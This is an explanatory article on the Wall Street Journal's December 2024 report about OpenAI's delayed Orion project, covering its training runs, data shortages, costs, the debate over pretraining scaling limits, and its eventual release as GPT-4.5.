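# The Wall Street Journal's December 2024 report on OpenAI's Orion, and how it held up

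## What did the Journal report about Orion?

*The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, by Deepa Seetharaman, is a Wall Street Journal article about Orion, OpenAI's project to develop GPT-5. The Journal published it late on 20 December 2024. GPT-5 was meant to succeed GPT-4, the large language model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released in March 2023. Seetharaman reported that OpenAI had worked on Orion for more than 18 months and had carried out at least two large training runs. According to her article, the model was at best better than OpenAI's existing ones, but by less than the company's researchers had hoped. The project was also late, very expensive and short of good training data, and it was unclear when or whether it would work.

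In October 2024 investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, in large part because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted that GPT-5 would be a "significant leap forward". People hoped the model would do everything from making new scientific discoveries to booking flights, according to Techzine's *Too little data in the world to fuel GPT-5*, and researchers wanted it to make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, or at least to admit doubt. OpenAI had no fixed test for whether a model deserved the name GPT-5, and executives would decide mostly by gut feeling. So when the Journal's sources described the results as disappointing, they were comparing them with what researchers had hoped for, which outsiders had no way to check.

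Two former OpenAI employees told Jeremy Kahn, for his 2025 Fortune article *The $19.6 billion pivot*, that the company first meant Orion to be GPT-5. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 instead.

### How developers train a model

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely next time. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, such as a word, a piece of a word, or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about three quarters of a word per token in English.

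Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal of language and fact but has not been trained to answer questions or follow instructions. That training is part of post-training, the term for everything developers do to the model after pretraining. Post-training includes training on human feedback, as well as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

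Reasoning models get their main ability from post-training, in which developers train them to work through a problem in written steps before answering. OpenAI did this with o1, which it released in September 2024. These models take longer to reply and are better at mathematics and code. Kahn noted in early 2025 that they were not much better than GPT-4 at writing or summarising.

A training run is one continuous attempt to train a model on a computing cluster. For the largest models, it lasts months and uses tens of thousands of chips. Developers choose the design and most of the data beforehand and test both in smaller runs, which are cheap enough to repeat. According to Seetharaman, Orion's problems were largely ones that the smaller runs had failed to reveal.

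### Two large runs

People with knowledge of the matter told Seetharaman that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and closest partner, had expected to see the new model around the middle of 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5, reportedly coming this summer, is "materially better" than GPT-4*, Business Insider had earlier found two anonymous sources who expected GPT-5 that summer and said some corporate customers had already seen demonstrations. The same people may have spoken to both outlets, but Business Insider reported the date months earlier, before there was a missed deadline to explain.

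The first large effort in the Journal's timeline was a training run called Arrakis, which OpenAI started in mid-2023. It also tested a proposed new design for Orion. The run went slowly, which suggested that the larger run planned to follow it would take extremely long and be correspondingly expensive. OpenAI's researchers made technical changes to Orion in response. They also concluded that they needed more varied, higher-quality data, and that the public internet did not have enough of it.

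In the first months of 2024, OpenAI's researchers launched a couple of smaller training runs with better data to build confidence. Altman already sounded confident in public. In April, he told students at Stanford that OpenAI could say "with a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4.

By May the researchers felt ready for another large run, which they expected to last through November. That timing fits a post of 28 May 2024 about a new safety committee, in which OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". The post does not name Orion, but OpenAI made no public statement so close to any other step in the Journal's chronology. A run lasting through November would also end too late for this version of the model to meet Microsoft's mid-2024 date.

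During the run, researchers discovered that the data was less varied than they had thought, which could limit how much Orion would learn. The problem had not shown up in the smaller runs, probably because they used too little of the data to reveal how repetitive it was. By then OpenAI had spent too much time and money to start again. The researchers looked for more varied data and added it during training. Seetharaman could not establish whether that helped.

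Nearly all of this comes from unnamed people, whom the article describes as close to the project or as having knowledge of the matter. Those descriptions don't show how many people spoke or how closely they were involved in the training. Techzine noted that OpenAI and Microsoft declined to comment to the Journal. OpenAI had also not replied to a request for comment when PYMNTS, another trade site, published its summary, *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*. The delay is better supported than the rest because Altman had said in November that OpenAI would release nothing called GPT-5 in 2024.

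### Two accounts of Arrakis

The Information, a technology news site, had described a different role for Arrakis 14 months earlier. In October 2023, its reporters Jon Victor and Aaron Holmes wrote that OpenAI's engineers began work on the model in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT became popular. OpenAI wanted it to make the chatbot cheaper to run. Success would also have shown Microsoft how quickly OpenAI could produce successive models, as the two companies finished negotiating a $10 billion investment. OpenAI scrapped the launch by the middle of 2023 because the model ran less efficiently than the company expected. Some Microsoft executives were disappointed, according to *OpenAI’s winning streak falters with reported failure of ‘Arrakis’ project* (Meyer, 2023).

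The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model* preserves more of that reporting, which came from two people familiar with the project. OpenAI wanted Arrakis to be as capable as GPT-4 but with a partly sparse design, in which only some parts of the network process a given input, whereas a dense model uses all of them. Training began in the spring of 2023. The team soon saw that performance was not good enough and spent a month trying to fix it, after which OpenAI's leadership ended the project. The sparse design had done well in early tests but failed in the larger model, for reasons that remained unclear.

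Both accounts describe a disappointing new design from 2023 called Arrakis, but they differ on its purpose. The earlier report describes it as a cheaper equivalent of GPT-4, and the Journal describes it as a trial for GPT-4's successor. Victor and Holmes reported that OpenAI had dropped the launch by mid-2023, which is when the training run started according to Seetharaman. The earlier report also emphasised the model's inefficiency in use, while the Journal's sources complained that training was slow.

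The project could have been both a cheaper GPT-4 and a test of a design for GPT-5. A sparse design does less arithmetic on each token, which saves money in both training and use, so engineers building a cheap GPT-4 with it had good reason to consider it for GPT-5 too. This is conjecture, but it would fit what Altman told the US Senate under oath in May 2023, that OpenAI was not then training what would be GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. A first attempt at GPT-5 is harder to square with that testimony.

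The Journal's story is worse for OpenAI if Arrakis was an Orion run, because OpenAI would then have tried twice to build its next flagship and been disappointed both times. If The Information was right, the chronology contains one full-scale attempt at GPT-5, the run of May 2024, and an earlier failure in a project with a more modest goal.

### Writing new data

OpenAI tried to create the data it could not find. It hired people, including software engineers and mathematicians, to write new code and solve math problems for Orion to learn from, and it also drew on experts in theoretical physics. The workers also wrote explanations of what they had done. An explanation gives the model more text and shows a method that might work on similar problems. Finished code and proofs are plentiful on the internet, but people seldom publish the reasoning behind them.

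The process is slow, and Seetharaman gave some numbers to show it, which Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* reproduced. A thousand people writing 5,000 words a day would need months to produce a billion tokens, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on an estimated 13 trillion. The sum is easy to finish:

- A thousand people at 5,000 words each write 5 million words a day. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 6.7 million tokens.
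- A billion tokens therefore takes them 150 days, with no days off.
- Thirteen trillion tokens is 13,000 times as much, or 1.95 million days. That is a little over 5,300 years.

To do it in a year, OpenAI would need about 5.3 million writers, each working at a pace few professional authors keep up. The 13 trillion is an outside estimate, since OpenAI has never disclosed how much data it used for GPT-4. But even if the true figure were a tenth of that, the thousand writers would need more than 500 years.

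A thousand people writing for five months would add less than 0.01 per cent to GPT-4's data, so paid writing could not have replaced the internet as the main source of pretraining data. Paying for it makes sense only if a token of expert explanation is far more useful for training than an ordinary one, at least for the skills the experts demonstrate, and the sources gave no measurement of that.

OpenAI also wanted to use synthetic data for Orion, which AI models generate and which has no such limit on volume. The known danger is that models trained on too much machine output get worse, which researchers call model collapse. According to TechSpot's summary of the article, OpenAI believed it could avoid this problem by using data from o1, its reasoning model. Anthropic, a rival developer, told Kahn that claims of model collapse were "very overstated", but granted that the quality and quantity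 of data were real difficulties.

All this is fair evidence that OpenAI thought it was short of data, since a company would not pay mathematicians to write out solutions if it could download equally good ones. But the claim that the public internet did not have enough is a judgement by OpenAI's researchers that the Journal passed on. It concerns the kind of data they wanted for this model, so it is narrower than the article's suggestion that the whole world might not have enough data to make GPT-5 smart enough.

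### Staff, chips and money

The project also suffered from upheaval at the company. OpenAI's board fired Altman in late 2023 and soon reinstated him. In 2024, more than two dozen key executives, researchers and long-serving employees left, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Alec Radford, lead author of several of OpenAI's scientific papers, announced his departure the day before the article appeared. Rivals constantly tried to poach the remaining researchers, sometimes offering them millions of dollars.

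Orion's researchers competed for computing power with OpenAI teams working on other products. Altman had already blamed the delay on the release of o1, according to TechSpot. The major staff departures are public record, unlike most of the story. Their effect on Orion is much harder to determine, because nobody outside the company can tell how the May 2024 run would have gone with a stable staff and more chips.

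The best-known number in the article is half a billion dollars. Seetharaman wrote that a six-month training run can cost around that much in computing alone, based on public and private estimates of various aspects of the training. When Slashdot retold the story, it added in brackets that each of the two large runs had cost that much, though her figure was a general estimate for a six-month run. Slashdot's claim is hard to defend for Arrakis, because if training began in the spring and the project was over by the middle of the year, the run lasted less than six months.

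The Journal's estimate is believable as an order of magnitude. Altman had said that training runs for models of GPT-5's size or larger could cost as much as $1 billion, which Kahn explained as the price of renting computing time, not building data centres. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Like Altman's figure, the Journal's estimate covers only computing, so it excludes salaries and the cost of the paid mathematicians.

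The sources' harshest criticism was that Orion had not advanced enough to justify the enormous expense of keeping it running. That expense is what OpenAI pays to serve the finished model to users, as distinct from the cost of training it. Some summaries blurred the two; Techzine, for example, referred only to the new model's huge cost. OpenAI pays for a training run once, but it pays to run the model every time it replies, and a larger model generally needs more computation per token. Even the best model a company has built can therefore be a poor product if customers won't pay enough extra for the improvement. The sources' judgment also depends on chip prices and on what else OpenAI could offer at the time, both of which can change while the model stays the same.

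In its broadest claim, which is partly implied, the article suggests that the method behind GPT-4, pretraining a bigger model on more data, was becoming less effective. Seetharaman set Orion's troubles within an industry-wide debate over whether AI progress was levelling off, and quoted Sutskever, who had recently told a conference that data was no longer growing because "we have but one internet". The article also described reasoning models as another way forward.

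The two runs are weak evidence of a general limit. One used a design that trained too slowly, and the other used a data set that was less varied than its makers believed. Engineers might correct either fault in the next attempt, without any change in what larger runs can achieve. The case for a general limit depends much more on the shortage of data, which would affect every developer and get worse as models grew.

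Stated so that later evidence can count for or against them, the article's claims are these:

1. The project was late: Microsoft had expected the model around the middle of 2024.
2. At least two large training runs fell short of what OpenAI's researchers had hoped for.
3. Orion's gains over OpenAI's existing models did not justify its running cost.
4. A six-month training run cost about half a billion dollars in computing.
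5. The public internet did not have enough varied, high-quality data for the model.
6. By implication, making pretraining bigger was losing its force.

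## Why did people disagree about whether pretraining had hit a limit?

The Journal was the last of four news organisations to report, within six weeks, that larger training runs were disappointing the companies that paid for them. Readers drew opposite conclusions from these reports, partly because "hitting a wall" could mean several things and few people said which they meant.

### The reports of November 2024

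On 9 November 2024, Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati reported in The Information that OpenAI's GPT models were improving more slowly. Employees who had used or tested Orion said it was better than earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 flagship. One employee said Orion was better at language tasks but might not beat earlier models at coding, and it might also cost more to run. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, quoted the report at length in The Obsolete Newsletter.

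OpenAI had expected more from Orion. In May, Altman told staff that it would likely be significantly better than the last flagship model. Early results were encouraging. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, though other accounts of the same report give the figure as 20 per cent.

Two days later, Hu and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, that researchers at several major developers had met delays and poor results in trying to outdo GPT-4, according to three people. Sutskever said on the record that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

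Bloomberg then named the other companies in an article that TechCentral republished. Three people said that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had trained a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus and found that it improved on its predecessor by less than its size and cost warranted, according to one person. Anthropic had also removed the words "coming soon" from its web page about the model, which a spokesman called a marketing decision.

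Earlier reports had covered Orion's small gain, its running cost and the shortage of data before December. Seetharaman added the history behind them, describing the two large runs and their dates, the repetitive data, the cost estimate and the hired mathematicians. The four reports support one another, but less strongly than four independent confirmations would, because each relied on a few unnamed people and some may have spoken to more than one reporter. The reports also differ on timing, with Bloomberg's sources saying that OpenAI finished an initial round of training in September and the Journal reporting that researchers expected the run to last through November.

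### Four meanings of "wall"

People who wrote that AI had hit a wall could mean any of these:

- **The scaling law had broken.** Larger runs no longer reduced prediction error by as much as smaller runs implied.
- **The gains no longer repaid their cost.** The law still held, but each improvement had become too expensive.
- **Usable data was running out.**
- **Particular runs had gone badly**, because of a poor design, poor data or failing hardware.

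| Report | Law had broken | Gains not worth the cost | Data running out | Runs went badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Information | No direct evidence | Orion might cost more to run | Yes | No |
| Hu and Tong | Sutskever's remark about a plateau | No | Yes | Hardware failures and power shortages, in general terms |
| Bloomberg | One person's view that Claude 3.5 Opus gained too little for its size | Yes | Yes, especially code for Orion | No |
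| Seetharaman | By implication only | Yes | Yes | Yes: a slow design, then repetitive data |

The claim that the scaling law had broken has the least support. Establishing it would require comparing a large run's prediction error with the error forecast from smaller runs. None of the reports contained either number, and their sources were describing how good the models seemed.

### What the scaling law predicts

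The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (another word for weights), on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
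- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E, which they put at 1.69, is the error that even a perfect model would make, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A/N^0.34, where A is 406.4, is the extra error due to the model's limited size.
- B/D^0.28, where B is 410.7, is the extra error due to limited training data.

Researchers call this the Chinchilla formula, after a model the team built to test its advice. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of data. It beat a model four times its size that used the same training compute.

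A larger run can shrink only the last two terms, which together make up the reducible error. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each therefore grows by the square root of ten, or about 3.16 times:

- The size term shrinks by a factor of 3.16^0.34, or 1.48, which is a cut of 32 per cent.
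- The data term shrinks by a factor of 3.16^0.28, or 1.38, which is a cut of 28 per cent.

Ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the reducible error. A hundred times the compute removes about half, because N and D each become ten times larger, which cuts their terms by 54 and 48 per cent.

The total error changes much less, because E does not change. For Chinchilla the formula gives a loss of 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to 1.86. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct token (the geometric mean) would rise from 14.4 to 15.5 per cent. The gain is this small even when the law holds exactly, so a modest gain from a tenfold increase in compute does not show that the law has failed.

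The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was also an unusually high standard for Orion. Hoffmann and colleagues list GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵, more than sixty times as many. If Orion used ten times GPT-4's compute, the formula would predict a smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI had not disclosed Orion's training compute, so outsiders could not make the comparison.

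The exact exponents matter little here. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, give cuts of about a third for ten times the compute and 55 to 57 per cent for a hundred times. The advice to increase model size and data together has also held up, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025).

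Extrapolation is a bigger problem. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's forecasts got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones grew. Orion was far larger than any of the models used to fit the formula. If it had missed the forecast, the formula itself might have been wrong, and another curve might have fitted both the small runs and the large one.

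Under the same formula, a data shortage can make gains disappointing even while the law holds. Suppose a company with a model like Chinchilla has no more data and spends ten times the compute on size alone. The reducible error then falls by 18 per cent, instead of the 29 per cent possible if the data grew too. With the corrected figures, it falls by 29 per cent instead of 34. Repetitive data has a similar effect. Hoffmann and colleagues found that their results carried over to other data sets as long as the model saw the data only once, so a data set full of near-copies is worth less than its token count suggests. According to the Journal, the data for the second large run was repetitive.

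A model can also get better at predicting text without becoming more useful. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on how performance at particular tasks changes as pretraining loss falls. Performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more reassuring result, that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if their pretraining data is the same. But Orion's data differed from GPT-4's, because OpenAI had trained Orion partly on synthetic data from GPT-4 and o1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*. Orion could therefore have predicted text better than GPT-4 without being better at coding, which would match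 what the employees described.

### Was there enough text left?

Sutskever made the best-known case for a data limit on 13 December 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Dastin (2024), in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, quoted him as saying that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". His reason, which the Journal also quoted, was that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. According to the transcript in *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, he qualified this by saying that the existing data would still let the field go quite far, which Dastin's report left out.

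The talk therefore predicted an end without giving a date, whereas Sutskever had told Reuters a month earlier that the plateau had already arrived. Only the Reuters remark supports a limit in 2024, and he gave no figures for it. He had left OpenAI in May, as the second large run was starting, so he was not there when it finished. Lovely pointed out that Sutskever also had a stake in the question, since his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had far less money than its competitors.

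Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of AI training, estimated that month how large a training run could get before text ran short. Nesov guessed that at least 50 trillion tokens of public web text were good enough to use, and cited experiments in which models could be trained on the same text five times with little loss. At 60 tokens per parameter, the resulting 250 trillion tokens would suit a model of about 4 trillion parameters and a run of about 6 × 10²⁷ operations, or 300 times the estimate for GPT-4. Fifteen repetitions would raise the limit to 5 × 10²⁸, with some loss of quality. Nesov estimated that the largest training systems of 2024 could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in four months, so the quantity of text should not yet have been a serious obstacle.

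This estimate depends on the guess of 50 trillion tokens, and on experiments with repeated text that used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute in question. It also covers only quantity, while OpenAI's researchers complained about variety and quality. The estimate and the complaint could both be right, because the web may hold enough text for a much larger run but too little expert mathematics and unfamiliar code. Sutskever and Nesov both expected web text to run out eventually, so they disagree less than they seem to.

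### Altman, Marcus and Amodei

Altman responded to the November reports by posting "there is no wall" on X. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, replied about seven hours later. He asked where GPT-5 was if he was wrong. *AI Quotation of the Year* (O'Toole, 2024) reproduces both posts.

Altman did not say whether he meant pretraining or AI progress in general. OpenAI's work at the time fits the broader meaning better. Altman had recently told Reddit users that the next thing to feel like a giant breakthrough would be agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, was more explicit. In October he asked an audience whether developers were really going to train models that cost hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and said that "at some point, the scaling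 paradigm breaks down". In January he described o1 as "a new scaling paradigm", according to Fortune (2025). Brown thus accepted that cost would limit larger training runs, but expected progress to continue by other means.

Marcus thought Altman's February 2025 announcement that Orion would become GPT-4.5 settled the matter. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, Marcus (2025) inferred that OpenAI could get no further with the model and did not dare call it GPT-5. He concluded that pure scaling, meaning adding only data and parameters, had failed. The new name is good evidence that Orion disappointed OpenAI, and it counts against Altman's earlier promises. But it provides little evidence about the scaling law, because OpenAI had no numerical standard for the name GPT-5 and Marcus had no figures for Orion's prediction error. Marcus also relied on the Journal's article, so his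 post does not independently confirm it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shared Marcus's view that scaling laws are not "laws of the universe." On a podcast that Bloomberg quoted, Amodei called them "empirical regularities." He said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain, and he named a shortage of data as one thing that could stop progress.

In January 2025, Amodei gave a hypothetical example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in which a $1 million model might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. In this example the scaling law holds, but each further gain of 20 percentage points requires a model that costs ten times as much. Someone who has to pay for the next model may well conclude that pretraining has hit a limit, even though others see no limit because the gains are steady.

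Altman, Amodei and Marcus all had reasons besides the evidence to hold their views. Altman and Amodei needed investors to keep paying for larger models, and Marcus had a three-year-old prediction to defend.

### What happened to Claude 3.5 Opus

On 11 December, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, published the most detailed reply to the November reports, *Scaling Laws*. In it, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) compared pretraining to the clock speed of computer processors. When clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s, chipmakers put several cores on each chip and computers kept improving. Similarly, they argued, developers could now spend more compute on post-training and on letting models reason for longer. The European think tank CFG also stressed, in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, that pretraining is only one part of AI development.

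This is a good argument against the idea that AI in general had stalled, but it does not show that larger pretraining runs were still worth their cost. Patel and colleagues conceded that those runs had become harder. They wrote that web data was growing more slowly than compute and that most of the unused text was of lower quality, although companies had barely begun to use video. They also pointed to the billions that companies were committing to data centres. That spending shows that executives were confident, but not necessarily in pretraining, because companies also use data centres to run models and do post-training.

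They contradicted Bloomberg on Claude 3.5 Opus, writing that the model had improved as its size implied and that Anthropic kept it for internal use. They said it generated synthetic data and helped to judge answers in the training of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model that cost much less to run. Seven weeks later, Amodei wrote that no larger or more expensive model had played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* connected his denial to the rumour about Opus.

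Amodei's denial may be narrower than it looks. He dated Sonnet's training to nine to twelve months earlier, in the first months of 2024, while SemiAnalysis was writing about the updated version that Anthropic released in October. Still, Amodei was writing under his own name about his own company, and SemiAnalysis named no source. In the same essay he mentioned that companies sometimes train larger models that "needed more than one try to get right". He did not connect this to Opus, but it shows that large runs can fail for ordinary reasons.

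SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg agree that Anthropic had a larger and better model that it had not put on sale. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis attributed this to the model's cost. Their defence of scaling therefore supports the claim that the gains from larger models no longer justified their cost, at least for models sold directly to customers.

### The announcement of o3

On 20 December, hours before the Journal published its article, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. The model solved about 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Nine days earlier, SemiAnalysis had put the best score on it at 2 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in software, o3 scored about 70 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Altman mocked the Journal on X for running a story about a late "next great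 leap" so soon after the announcement.

The joke was a better criticism of the headline than of the reporting. The improvement in o3 came from reasoning, which Seetharaman had described as another way forward, and OpenAI did not present the model as the product of a much larger pretraining run. So o3 could be a great advance even if everything the Journal's sources said about Orion was true.

Efrati, who had co-written the first report on Orion's small gains, argued that even a slightly better base model helps the reasoning models built on it. One reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens correct attempts, so the model must already produce some. Small gains also compound over a long solution. A model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time completes a 50-step solution correctly in 22 per cent of attempts, compared with 36 per cent for a model that gets each step right 98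 per cent of the time.

Hu and Tong had reported in November that OpenAI planned to apply o1's training to larger base models. Orion might therefore be worth more as the basis of a reasoning model than as a chatbot. A larger base model makes each step of reasoning more expensive, but Lovely noted that a smarter model might need fewer steps, and that it was unclear which effect would be greater.

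## What did Orion turn out to be?

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, ten weeks after the Journal's article. In April, OpenAI published a recorded discussion, "Pre-Training GPT-4.5", in which Altman questioned three of the people who built the model. The release and the recording settle some of the Journal's claims, but parts of others still depend on anonymous sources.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-4.5

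In a short roadmap on 12 February, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman announced that OpenAI would next ship GPT-4.5, "the model we called Orion internally". It would be OpenAI's "last non-chain-of-thought model", meaning the last without built-in reasoning. GPT-5 would follow as a system that combined several of OpenAI's technologies, including o3. Asked when the two would appear, Altman replied "weeks / months".

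The claim that OpenAI had once intended Orion as GPT-5 comes from the two former employees who spoke to Kahn and from earlier press reports. Altman did not say this in the roadmap. When Kahn asked whether OpenAI had been unable to make a GPT model good enough for the name GPT-5, a spokesperson replied only that the company was still improving both its GPT models and its reasoning models.

The recording gives some reason to doubt the former employees. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, quotes a member of the team describing "the convention of each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". Two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one, so a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to half a number. The team said it had aimed for a tenfold increase, so by that convention GPT-4.5 would have been the natural name from the start.

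But OpenAI gave this explanation after it had chosen the name. In April 2024, a month before the main run began, Altman was still promising students a GPT-5 much smarter than GPT-4. Executives may have hoped that a tenfold run would produce a model good enough to be called GPT-5, especially if they meant to decide by gut feeling, as the Journal reported. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also concludes that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5.

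A commenter on an internet forum suggested that OpenAI had planned a much larger run and that the promised computing power never arrived. This is conjecture, and implausible for a full hundredfold run. Josh You of Epoch AI calculated for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that such a run would need about 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for months, and estimated that OpenAI had only about 500,000 chips in total at the start of 2025. A smaller shortfall is possible. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in the recording that no single cluster had enough compute, so the team had to train across several.

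The release confirms the first claim, that the project was late. The claim that Microsoft expected a model around mid-2024 still relies on unnamed sources, but GPT-4.5 arrived about eight months after that date, and the model that OpenAI did call GPT-5 arrived in August 2025. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, attributed the long gap since GPT-4 to the company's focus on reasoning (Kantrowitz, 2025, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*), an explanation that does not dispute the delay.

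### What the model could do

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compared the model with GPT-4o, the company's standard chat model, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model at its highest setting:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
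| MMMU (questions with images) | 74.4% | 69.1% | no score |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. It was far behind o3-mini in mathematics and in fixing software bugs, although it scored three times as high on the freelance jobs. On SWE-bench Verified it also trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had scored 49 per cent. You told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". That is an outsider's belief, but it fits what the employee told The Information, that Orion might not beat earlier models at coding.

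GPT-4.5 improved most clearly in factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, it answered 62.5 per cent correctly and invented answers to 37.1 per cent, while GPT-4o got 38.2 per cent right and invented 61.8 per cent. Each model's figures add up to almost exactly 100, so both hardly ever declined to answer, and GPT-4.5 invented less because it knew more. The reasoning model o1 got 47 per cent right and invented 44 per cent, so it may have declined about a tenth of the questions. OpenAI's researchers had wanted a model that made fewer mistakes or at least admitted doubt, and on this test GPT-4.5 made fewer mistakes but rarely admitted doubt.

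The model's system card, OpenAI (2025), reported a similar result for questions about people. GPT-4.5 invented answers 19 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-4o and 20 per cent for o1. On most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, GPT-4.5 scored below o1 and o3-mini. The card also described it as "not a frontier model", but Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that OpenAI deleted the phrase within hours.

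The gains were harder to see in ordinary use. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 57 to 63 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. In *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, Willison quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, who had a few days' early access. Karpathy found everything "a little bit better" but had trouble pointing to how, and remembered the same trouble when comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5.

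### Price and withdrawal

OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, according to 3DTested's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman*. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens therefore cost 22.5 cents with GPT-4.5 and 1 cent with GPT-4o. Few users would pay more than twenty times as much for an answer they would prefer about six times in ten.

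GPT-4.5's price may overstate what it cost to run, because a company that is short of chips, as OpenAI was, may charge more to keep demand down. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI first offered the model in ChatGPT only to subscribers paying $200 a month, and that Altman apologised for having run out of chips and promised "hundreds of thousands" more soon. But OpenAI also attributed the price to the model's size, and wrote on launch day that it had not decided whether to keep offering GPT-4.5 through its API, the service that lets developers build the model into their own software.

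Part of the gap came from how cheap other models had become. By then OpenAI was selling GPT-4o, which did most jobs for far less than GPT-4.5. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* estimated that the model might use about 600 billion parameters on each token, while tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* cites reports of 280 billion for GPT-4. If both figures are right, GPT-4.5 needed only about twice as much arithmetic per token as GPT-4.

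In April 2025, less than two months after launching GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from the API on 14 July. It said the new GPT-4.1 performed as well or better in many important respects, while costing much less and responding much faster. Summify's *GPT-4.5* describes GPT-4.1 as a smaller and cheaper replacement that was often good enough.

This confirms the third claim, that Orion's gains did not justify its running cost, at least for sales to developers. By replacing the model so soon, OpenAI reached the same judgement as the Journal's sources. The SimpleQA results show that Orion was still much more knowledgeable than the model it was meant to improve on.

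### OpenAI's account of the training

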